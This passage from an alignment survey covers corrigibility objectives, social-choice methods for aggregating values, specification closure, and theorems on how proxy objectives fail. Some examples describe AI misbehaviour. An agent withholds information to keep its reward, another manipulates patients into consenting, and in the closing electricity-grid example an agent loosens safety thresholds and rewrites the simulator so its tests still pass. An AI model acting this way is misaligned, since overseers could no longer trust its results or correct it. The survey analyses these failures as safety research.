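This is stronger than the result in the original off-switch game, where the agent stops deferring if the human errs too often. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the assistant got its highest average payoff, 1.75, by sometimes not asking. Nayebi's assistant always asks, but it can also send messages. If it truthfully tells the person which system its code suits, the person can approve exactly the right cases, and the average payoff rises to 2.

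The truthfulness objective does not require the assistant to volunteer this information, because staying silent is not lying. The assistant has a reason to speak only if its task score improves when the person decides well. Unconditional deference also has a drawback. If the human in the game were the toddler in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' self-driving car, Nayebi's agent would wait for the toddler's approval.

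Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. A corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves bad plans, and an agent can do good by overriding its overseer. To guarantee that his agent does no harm on average, he needs two further assumptions:

- *Vigilance.* The overseer always stops a plan when, on the information she has, stopping has the higher expected value.
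- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down at the start has an expected value of at least zero. This could fail for an agent that runs a hospital's ventilators.

Real systems would learn the five objectives imperfectly. For a single decision, Nayebi's upper bound on the probability of failure is proportional to the errors in learning and planning.

The guarantee for many decisions is much weaker than it first appears, because it covers only agents that care very little about the future. The theorem assumes that three safety margins are all larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ). Here S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, and the discount factor γ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. One of the margins can never exceed α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, S is more than 4α₄. The assumption therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, which means that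 γ must be below 1/9.

A longer 2025 version of *Core Safety Values* proposes increasing the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1. That does not solve the problem, because larger weights also increase S.

The limit on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Over T rounds, the errors are multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹. If γ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 for one round, 21 for two and 421 for three. For ten rounds it is about 540 billion, so the theorem gives no useful assurance unless the errors are almost zero.

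The design might still work better than the theorem shows. In the discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment*, a commenter doubted that strict priorities would work, because an agent uncertain about the future could always find a way to improve its first objective slightly and would never consider the others. Nayebi answered that the four safety objectives are tested one step at a time, so meeting them doesn't depend on long-range predictions. The commenter agreed that this worked mathematically, but said the challenge was to build a real AI that is short-sighted about exactly these objectives.

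If someone hacks the agent, the proofs about its original objectives no longer apply. Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Such a program could also determine whether any given program will eventually stop, which is known to be impossible (the halting problem). He recommends repeated checks over a limited number of steps instead.

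The 2025 version called the framework "implementable" and suggested ways to estimate each objective in language models, such as testing truthfulness against factual sources. The published version instead says the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models and leaves methods for learning the objectives to future work.

### A rule against killing everyone

None of the five objectives mentions human life. A reader of Nayebi's summary asked him to add "don't kill all the humans" to the core, arguing that people cannot correct an AI if they are all dead. The reader wondered whether the rule would fit under deference or the off switch, or would need a sixth objective.

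Nayebi placed the rule under low impact, as one more measure the agent should not change. The reader objected that this was rather far down the list, since an off switch is pointless if nobody is alive to use it. Nayebi said the rule could go under the off switch instead, but that low impact was enough, because killing everyone would remove so many future options for people to intervene and recover that it could never be the agent's best choice. The reader deferred to his expertise but still strongly wanted the rule included.

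The reader was right to worry about the ranking. In the single-decision game, the agent has one plan and can carry it out, submit it for approval or switch itself off. Suppose the agent knows that the plan would kill everyone and that the manager will approve it by mistake. Switching itself off violates deference, which outranks low impact, so the agent submits the plan and everyone dies. Nayebi's answer is better when the agent has more choices. If the agent can also propose doing nothing, that proposal satisfies deference as well as submitting the plan does, and it has no impact.

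The protection also depends on how the agent measures impact. The low-impact score averages the changes in all the chosen measures. If human survival is one of 20 measures, extinction adds only 1/20 to the penalty through that measure. Nayebi expects extinction to change many other measures too, which is plausible if the designers choose measures that depend on people. But the proofs do not require any particular measures, so the agent can meet the formal definition of corrigibility even if human survival is not one of them.

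The score penalises changes in either direction. If a plague would kill everyone unless the agent intervened, saving them would carry the same penalty as killing people who would otherwise have lived. Designers could penalise only deaths, but they would then be specifying which changes are bad as well as asking for few changes.

A list of five objectives can therefore contain many more than five value judgements. "Low impact" is one entry in the table, but someone has to choose the list of things to preserve. Nayebi calls corrigibility "value set zero", a baseline that people could accept without agreeing on ethics. That description fits the off switch better than it fits the list of measures.

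The reader's argument that people must be alive to correct the AI also justifies less than the reader wanted, because one surviving operator could still press the switch. A rule that protects everyone else has to rest on the value of their lives, which goes beyond human control. Almost everyone shares that value, so including it would cause little dispute, but even a sympathetic reader needed more than control alone.

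Nayebi suggests that designers could also add measures of human well-being, such as whether the agent encourages face-to-face contact, and rank them below the safety objectives and above the task. Harms would presumably see each addition as another preference that could become distorted. Nayebi's lower bound gives little reason to stop at five objectives, since a sixth raises it by only 20%.

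## The case for specifying how values are decided

Somebody has to choose the measures that Nayebi's low-impact objective protects, and people may disagree about that choice just as they disagree about the last bed. Some philosophers and computer scientists would therefore have the framework specify how people should make such choices and leave the results open. The designers would fix a procedure F that takes the views of the people concerned and returns ψ, the specification in the notation of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. For the hospital, F might determine who sits on an ethics committee, how its members vote and how often they revote. If the members changed their minds about the last bed, the agent's rule would change too.

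### Principles that people could accept

Gabriel thinks it is a mistake to look for the true moral theory and program it into machines. Each of the leading Western theories either has very counterintuitive implications in some known case or leaves too much undecided, so none is likely to be the whole truth. Even someone who found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it by evidence and argument. The political philosopher John Rawls held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. A powerful AI system that followed one doctrine would impose it on people who reasonably reject it.

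Gabriel would look instead for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. One possibility is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people endorse the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are a good candidate. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, and others because these rights promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on physical violence, which don't help the hospital's agent choose between two patients. A right to health care is more relevant, but it has less support, and both patients could claim it.

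People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them.

Rawls's *veil of ignorance* is another way to look for fair principles. People imagine choosing rules without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society, so nobody can favour themselves. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off most. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to defend maximising average welfare instead.

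Gabriel also considers voting, which would show that people had actually endorsed a principle, whereas the veil shows only what they might endorse. In a later talk at the University of Oxford, on work with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Gabriel argued that the right target for alignment is whatever principles a fair process produces.

### Adding up conflicting views

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of turning many people's views into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, propose applying it to training chatbots. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* is trained to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained further to give answers that score well. Developers have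 to decide whom to ask, what form the feedback should take and how to combine it when people disagree.

One proposal adds a single step in which a jury ranks several answers to each question and an explicit voting rule merges the rankings. The reward model then learns from the result. A more ambitious version predicts how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then holds a simulated vote among a representative sample on each new question. Small children and animals can't easily state their preferences, so other people might have to represent them.

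Any such scheme needs a voting rule, and majority voting can fail even with three voters. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee must choose a rule for the last intensive-care bed.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Most years gained | Sickest patient | First to arrive |
| Ben | Sickest patient | First to arrive | Most years gained |
| Chloe | First to arrive | Most years gained | Sickest patient |

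Ana and Chloe prefer "most years gained" to "sickest patient". Ana and Ben prefer "sickest patient" to "first to arrive". But Ben and Chloe prefer "first to arrive" to "most years gained", so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever rule the committee adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

The chair could hold two votes, the first between two of the rules and the second between the winner and the remaining rule. If the first vote is between years gained and sickness, years gained wins and then loses to arrival. If it is between sickness and arrival, sickness wins and then loses to years gained. If it is between arrival and years gained, arrival wins and then loses to sickness. The chair can therefore decide which rule is adopted by choosing which two are voted on first.

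The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone in it does, and that the group's ranking of A and B depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only methods that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

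Real voting rules give up one of the conditions, usually the last, and can then produce different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, chooses B.

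The committee could instead have its members score each option by how strongly they support it, then add up the scores. Suppose that, out of 10, Ana gives years gained 10, sickness 9 and arrival 0. Ben gives them 0, 10 and 1, and Chloe gives them 8, 0 and 10. Sickness wins with 19 points, against 18 for years gained and 11 for arrival. But adding the scores assumes that a 9 from Ana means as much as a 9 from Ben would, and the committee can't check that from the scores alone. Members can also gain by exaggerating. Chloe prefers years gained to sickness, so she can raise her 8 to a 10 and make years gained win by 20 to 19.

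Conitzer and colleagues note that taking the median rating can discourage exaggeration when people are choosing a single number. It wouldn't stop Chloe, because her change also raises the median for years gained from 8 to 10, above the median of 9 for sickness. Under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes gain from tactics like hers.

The committee could also draw lots or keep the hospital's current rule. Drawing lots gives each rule an equal chance of being chosen, while keeping the current rule favours whoever it already benefits. The members' rankings aren't enough to determine which of these is fairest, so combining the rankings requires a further moral choice.

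### The voting rule inside chatbot training

Developers who never choose a voting rule may still be using one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey work showing that the standard way to train a reward model behaves like a Borda count. The Borda score of an answer y is the average, over rival answers y′, of the share of people who prefer y:

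Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ y′)]

With unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the model ranks answers exactly by this number.

The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Suppose 100 people rank three answers to a contested question. Fifty-five put a firm yes first, a hedged answer second and a firm no last. The other 45 put the hedged answer first, the no second and the yes last. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the hedged answer wins with 145 points, against 110 for the yes and 45 for the no, although a majority prefers the yes. This result follows from a rule that most developers adopted for statistical reasons.

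The same method is sensitive to near-copies of an option. To illustrate the general problem, Conitzer and colleagues describe a group that chooses a restaurant by counting first choices. Chinese food beats Indian food by 52% to 48%, until someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately. The supporters of Chinese food then split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of versions that happen to enter the training data can change what a model learns to prefer.

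### Contracts that other people complete

Procedures other than a vote can also decide values. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with an employment or sales contract. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each party owes in every possible circumstance, and nobody can write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 is incomplete as written, because the parties didn't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

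Contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. People can't foresee everything, and drafting takes effort. A court can't enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can verify, and a developer can't use a reward that no known method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Some gaps in contracts are deliberate, because the parties expect to renegotiate or want a court to decide later with better information.

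Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A new bed manager's contract may not mention lying to nurses, but she knows she mustn't do it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way. The framework would then refer to courts and social norms instead of trying to reproduce everything they require.

This gives law a larger role than a list of prohibited acts does. Boeglin (2026) draws a related contrast in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, between a "law-first approach" to alignment and earlier proposals that treat law as an umpire calling fouls. But courts usually decide after the event. The agent must fill tonight's hospital bed before any court has heard the case, though a ruling next year can improve the hospital's rule for later patients.

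In current AI training, annotators, the people who judge a model's answers, decide much of what the written principles leave open. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares them to judges because they have to apply abstract principles that conflict. It examines two datasets of annotators' judgements and describes how they implicitly put some principles ahead of others. But unlike judges, who usually publish their reasons and can be overruled by a higher court, annotators often just click on the better of two answers.

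A longer list of principles would not remove this discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a general principle never fully determines how it should be applied, so an account of alignment must also cover how people and models interpret it. A procedural framework for the hospital would therefore need rules for how the committee votes and who interprets "sickest" when two patients have different illnesses.

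### Whether a procedure only relocates the dispute

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views "merely relocates" moral commitments, since designers still decide who counts, how to measure people's views and which voting rule to use. Seth Baum (2020) made a similar objection in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, where he also argued that designers must settle these matters in advance and can't "let the AI figure it out".

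At the hospital, who sits on the committee could decide the result. A committee of only doctors might choose "most years gained", while a committee of patients already in the beds might choose "first to arrive".

Combining values requires a rule, even when they all belong to one person. Baum and Slavkovik imagine an AI moderator deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Keeping it supports public access and historical memory but counts against protecting children. Removing it protects children but suppresses history. Different rules can give different results from these same facts and values. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, the moderator may keep the photograph but not remove it. If any consideration against an option rules it out, the moderator may do neither.

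Some questions perhaps shouldn't go to a vote. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that each person should have the final say over certain matters, and Baum and Slavkovik apply this to devices that serve one user. A patient's refusal of an operation should count even if the whole ethics committee wants her to have it. A procedure therefore needs limits on what it may decide, and setting those limits is also a moral choice.

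A procedure also gives people a reason to influence what goes into it. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) warns that someone could shift society's values to change those of an AI system that copies them. A drug company that couldn't change the committee's voting rule might still pay for a campaign to change the members' minds.

Defenders of procedures can accept nearly all of this and still think that a dispute about procedures is easier to settle than one about values. People often accept a procedure whose results they dislike. Voters who lose an election usually obey the new government, even though they think its policies are wrong. Ben might likewise accept "most years gained" if a fair vote had chosen it, but not if a programmer had. Großmann thinks that a fair process still leaves designers to define fairness, but finds the approach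 more plausible than assuming one correct system of values.

Ana, Ben and Chloe could probably have agreed on the order of the votes before anyone knew the rankings. Once they know one another's rankings, choosing the order amounts to choosing the winner, so they will disagree about it just as they did about the bed. Agreeing in advance is harder when an AI system serves the whole world, because many people already know whether they belong to a majority.

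Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine what a democratic procedure could add. If we knew the correct rules for an AI system, we could justify imposing them by showing that they were correct. Since we don't know them, a vote by the people affected is meant to supply a political justification instead.

Another defence is that crowds make better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority in the group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters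 rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and that the same theorem could be used to defend decisions by a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that a moral question has a right answer, which the people who want a vote are often unsure about.

Steingrüber and Baum find the argument about coercion more promising, but it too works only if the system's rules really coerce its users, the coercion is illegitimate without a vote, a vote can legitimise it, and expert decisions can't prevent the problem. They suggest involving both experts and the public, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI. At the hospital, doctors could list the medically reasonable rules for the last bed, and a panel of residents could choose among them.

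### How deeply people disagree

The best-known survey of moral disagreement about machines is the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should spare. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

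The researchers then compared 130 countries and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included most of Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. A worldwide rule about age and intensive-care beds would therefore suit some regions better than others, even where people have the same general preference.

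The participants were volunteers, so they don't represent their countries' populations. The survey also recorded quick choices between two fixed outcomes, so it gives little evidence about two things a procedural framework depends on: what people would accept after discussion, and whether they would accept a rule they had voted against.

Public-input exercises deal more directly with rules for AI. In an early example from 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. They fell into two opinion groups, but most statements drew wide agreement. The resulting list of principles overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic had written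 itself.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their judgements of possible model answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not.

These results suggest that people agree about much of a chatbot's ordinary behaviour. They are weaker evidence about hard cases, because a list of widely supported statements leaves out the disputes that a procedure most needs to settle. In both exercises, the company also decided what to do with the answers. The exercises were therefore consultations, and participants who disagreed with the outcome had no particular reason to regard it as binding.

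Researchers have started to judge the resulting principles as well as the models trained on them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes criteria from legal and political philosophy, including clarity, coherence, fairness and consensus. The fairness and consensus criteria draw on Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone it governs. By that standard, the size of the majority matters less than whether the minority could accept the result.

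### Open and closed specifications

Even a rule that everyone accepts today may become a bad one. *The Specification Trap* argues that the danger in a specification comes from *closure*, when it stops updating from the process it governs. The paper discusses the familiar problems of learning values from people's past choices and of AI systems changing the world they were built for, and points out that some values cannot be weighed on a common scale. It argues that fixes for one of these problems tend to fail because of the others. For example, developers can collect more data on people's choices, but the data will record conflicts between values without showing how to resolve them.

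In one of its examples, the hospital's agent must get patients' explicit approval before changing their treatment. After months of friendly conversation, patients trust the agent so much that they approve changes they would once have refused. The agent obeys its rule, but the definition of consent now needs to exclude approval gained through manipulation, a distinction nobody drew when they wrote the rule.

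The paper describes four kinds of closure, which the hospital can illustrate.

| Kind of closure | What stops changing | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The model's internal settings | The agent no longer learns from new cases |
| Objective | The target it optimises | It goes on cutting waiting times after the managers' priorities change |
| Oversight | Real human correction | Managers approve every plan without reading it |
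| Conceptual | The meaning of its value terms | "Consent" still means a signed form |

A system counts as closed if its objective and its concepts are both fixed, even if it keeps learning in other ways. The paper accepts closed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, but its main concern is autonomous systems.

A fixed procedure F can become outdated, just as ψ can. The paper considers encoding a method for constructing moral principles instead of the principles themselves, but argues that designers would have to choose among competing methods, and that the chosen method might give different results in a world that AI had transformed. One remedy is to let people amend F, as many constitutions allow. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition can also rewrite itself.

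The paper's standard is that the system's values should develop continuously through contact with people and with the consequences of its actions. Regular amendment doesn't meet this standard. If the ethics committee meets monthly, the agent pursues a fixed target between meetings, which the paper calls "periodic re-closure".

That standard is hard to combine with a formal guarantee. A proof that a policy satisfies Monday's specification doesn't show that it satisfies Tuesday's. Periodic revision fits better with Dalrymple's proposal to run each policy for a limited time, because people could revise the specification and verify a new policy before the next run. The hospital would still have outdated rules for up to a month, but it would know which rules its proof covered.

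Openness creates other risks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an agent expecting people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to protect the current one. *The Specification Trap* acknowledges that an open system's values could drift or that someone could manipulate them. It argues that people can watch for these problems and step in, as they do with a child's moral development. This assumes that people can observe a machine's values as they form, and the paper concedes that current methods can't measure the relevant signs in leading models.

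### Aligning institutions as well

A fair procedure inside a badly designed institution may still produce bad results. Suppose the government pays the hospital more when its waiting list is shorter. The managers, the committee and the agent may all follow their rules, but the hospital will still gain by removing patients from the list without treating them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them, such as markets and regulators, at the same time. For the hospital, this would mean changing the payment rule along with the agent's objective.

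The proposal also calls for "thick" models of value, which have more structure than a preference ranking or a list of written principles. These models should separate people's lasting values from passing wants and represent the social setting of a choice. For example, a patient who agrees to leave hospital early may want to go home, or may have given in because the staff kept asking. A thick model should distinguish these cases, which a preference ranking would record identically.

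This requires the framework to specify more about values than a voting procedure does. Someone has to decide what makes a value lasting and which social pressures make a choice less genuine. The patient who gave in to the staff and the one who wanted to go home would cast the same vote, so counting votes can't determine how much weight each vote deserves.

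## Whether an incomplete specification leads to disaster

A specification will probably omit something or get something slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that a strong optimiser would turn such an error into an enormous loss, but a few examples can't show how general the danger is. Several researchers have since tried to prove when it arises.

The question also applies to current AI systems. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their training, developers train models on simplified stand-ins for what people want because real preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. These stand-ins are called proxy objectives, or proxies.

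### What happens to omitted attributes

The best-known model comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). In it, people care about L attributes of the world, and a state is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. People's utility U rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if its cost C, which also rises with each attribute, is at most 0. Each attribute has a minimum value.

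The designers give an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the L attributes. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

By Theorem 1, if a system eventually settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources on a listed one, so it would not have settled yet.

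Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0.

The site starts with 5 of each attribute, which uses all the resources (4 × 5² = 100) and gives the highest possible total value, 20. The designers list only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because community well-being is very hard to measure. The system takes resources from diversity and well-being until both reach 0, which raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each but lowers total value to 14.1.

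However, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the site had started with 2 of each attribute, its total value would have risen from 8 to 14.1, because most of its resources would have been unused at the start. Theorem 1 therefore does not imply that people end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state may even be the best one.

### When the loss has no limit

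Theorem 2's condition for an unlimited loss is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to people is *compact*. This means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u.

If the compactness condition holds, then for any utility level u, any proxy of this kind and any omitted attribute, there is a number B such that optimisation drives utility to u or below whenever that attribute's lower bound is less than B. The converse also holds, so compactness is both necessary and sufficient. But the theorem guarantees a loss of a given size only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

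On the recommendation site, no attribute can fall below 0. Once diversity and well-being reach 0, the system can't reduce them further, so total value never falls below 14.1.

Removing the floor would not change this, because the example uses the squares of the attributes. The square of −5 is 25, the same as the square of 5, so pushing well-being below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. The theorems assume that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but the sum of squares satisfies this only for attributes at 0 or above.

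A simpler example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem. People care about happiness x and beauty y, and total value is x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so lowering beauty always frees some resources. The system maximises happiness alone. Neth sets the floor for beauty at 0, and the other rows show what would happen with lower floors.

| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | Total value |
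|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −1,000 | 4.32 | −1,000 | −995.68 |

Lowering beauty from 0 to −1,000 gains only 0.07 of happiness, but the system accepts the trade because beauty doesn't affect its score.

Some proxies never cause this harm. Suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 5, people value beauty twice as much as happiness, and the system maximises beauty. Each unit of happiness it gives up allows one more unit of beauty, which people value more, so the trade is always worthwhile. Compactness fails in this case, but it tends to hold when people value each extra unit of an attribute less than the last, or when each extra unit requires giving up more of other attributes, so that a trade that was good at first becomes bad.

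These theorems support the case for full specification because they turn Yudkowsky's examples into a general result about omissions. They count against giving a maximising system a short list of goals, but not directly against Dalrymple's short list of prohibitions, because they assume that a higher level of any listed attribute always raises the score, whereas his features stop at 0.

### Neth's critique

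Neth, a philosopher, argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, partly because it is too weak. In the happiness example, people who start with 2 of each attribute end up slightly better off, as their total rises from 4 to 4.25, but people who start with 3 of each end up worse off, as their total falls from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on the starting point or the actual floors.

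In another respect the condition is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than −100, then every state the resource constraint allows is worth at least −100. The condition ignores the floors, so those states extend downward without end and the set isn't compact. But a proxy can do harm even if the harm has a limit. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others, and the system still ends up in the same corner.

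Neth proposes a replacement called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some omitted attribute be above its floor today, and that every possible state with this attribute at its floor be worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that running a system that settles on a final state will leave people worse off than never running it.

In the hospital example, if the agent's objective omits patients' survival, the relevant floor is a hospital where every patient dies. That would be worse than today's hospital no matter how short the queue became, so Actual Balance holds even if things can't become infinitely bad.

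Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. If the recommendation site starts with 4 of each attribute, for a total of 16, the condition fails because the site could reach a total of 17.3 with diversity at 0 and the other three attributes at 5.77. But the system ignores both well-being and diversity, so total value still falls to 14.1.

The result also holds only in the long run and assumes that the system can keep shifting resources until the omitted attribute reaches its floor. An agent that controls beds and budgets could not kill every patient without staff noticing. Neth accepts that the system's lack of control might prevent the failure but thinks it would be unwise to count on this. The argument is therefore much weaker for today's hospital software than for a system that could run a whole economy.

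Neth's critique makes the argument for full specification less dramatic but harder to dismiss. Neth also describes a dilemma that creates a problem for that view. The narrow utility functions people can write down fail under optimisation, while the broad ones that might capture what matters are too complicated to write down.

### When the values are almost right

Suppose the designers somehow include every human value, but with a few small errors. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study a system whose values have passed a strict test of similarity to human values. They call the system's values *catastrophic* if, whatever optimisation method it uses, the expected outcome approaches the worst possible one as its power grows.

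Their first example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. The switches can be in four states.

| State of the junction | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three states out of four, but it causes a crash because the state it misjudges is the one it rates highest. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a single misjudged state is enough to make catastrophic values possible. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 states, so a test would have to guarantee that the agent was right about all of them.

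Another of their theorems covers a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The designers choose a tolerance α and a probability β, then ensure that the probability of the agent's values differing from people's by more than α at a randomly sampled state is less than β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic value function meets this condition.

The proof builds such a function by starting with human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state, which raises that state's value to 1. A few other small changes keep the function in the right form. If β is one in a billion, the spike can be so thin that random sampling hits it less than once in a billion tries. A powerful optimiser will find it because it searches for the highest point instead of sampling at random.

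### When the trade-offs are wrong

Neth pointed out that a proxy can cover every attribute and still be too simple, for example if it adds the attributes together when their proper weights are unknown. Cross and colleagues examine proxies of this kind. Their agent cares about every attribute that people care about and always prefers more of each, but it may trade them off differently than people do.

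Such an agent avoids waste by moving toward the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. But some of those states may be terrible. The theorem states that, when the possible levels of the attributes have limits, a proxy of this kind can drive human value down to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less.

In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals but lowers satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both attributes will still lead the agent to give up satisfaction completely.

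The recommendation site can show how much it matters if the weights are wrong. In every row below, people still value the four attributes equally, and no attribute can fall below 0.

| What the system maximises | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, weighted equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| All four, with revenue counted double | 7.56 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 18.9 |
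| Revenue and engagement only | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| All four, with revenue counted ten times | 9.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 12.8 |
| Revenue only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A system that lists everything but gives revenue ten times its proper weight does more damage than one that omits diversity and well-being. Doubling revenue's weight does little harm. The theorem shows that sufficiently bad weights exist, but in this example small errors in the weights cause only small losses.

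This is a serious problem for full specification, because a complete list of human values does not make a powerful optimiser safe. People also disagree most about the right weights for those values, such as how much to spend on avoiding a small risk of death. The result therefore gives some support to using a procedure to settle such disputes, but not to any particular procedure, since a fair vote could also choose disastrous weights.

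### Whether training would produce such values

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but acknowledge that they don't show training is likely to produce one. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned.

Similarly, a school exam with a thousand questions can't rule out a student who knows only those thousand answers, but such students are rare. Estimating how rare catastrophic proxies are would require knowing how probable each value function is after training. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make isolated spikes unlikely. But they add that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so this evidence alone doesn't give a probability.

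Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap between the intended goal and the trained model is inevitable, because designers misdescribe what they want and training only approximates the description. This makes small errors practically certain, but not catastrophic ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that some proxy measures stay harmless and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make outcomes worse. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

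*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe with virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information. In the paper's example, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on regular simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then rewrites the simulator so the software still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

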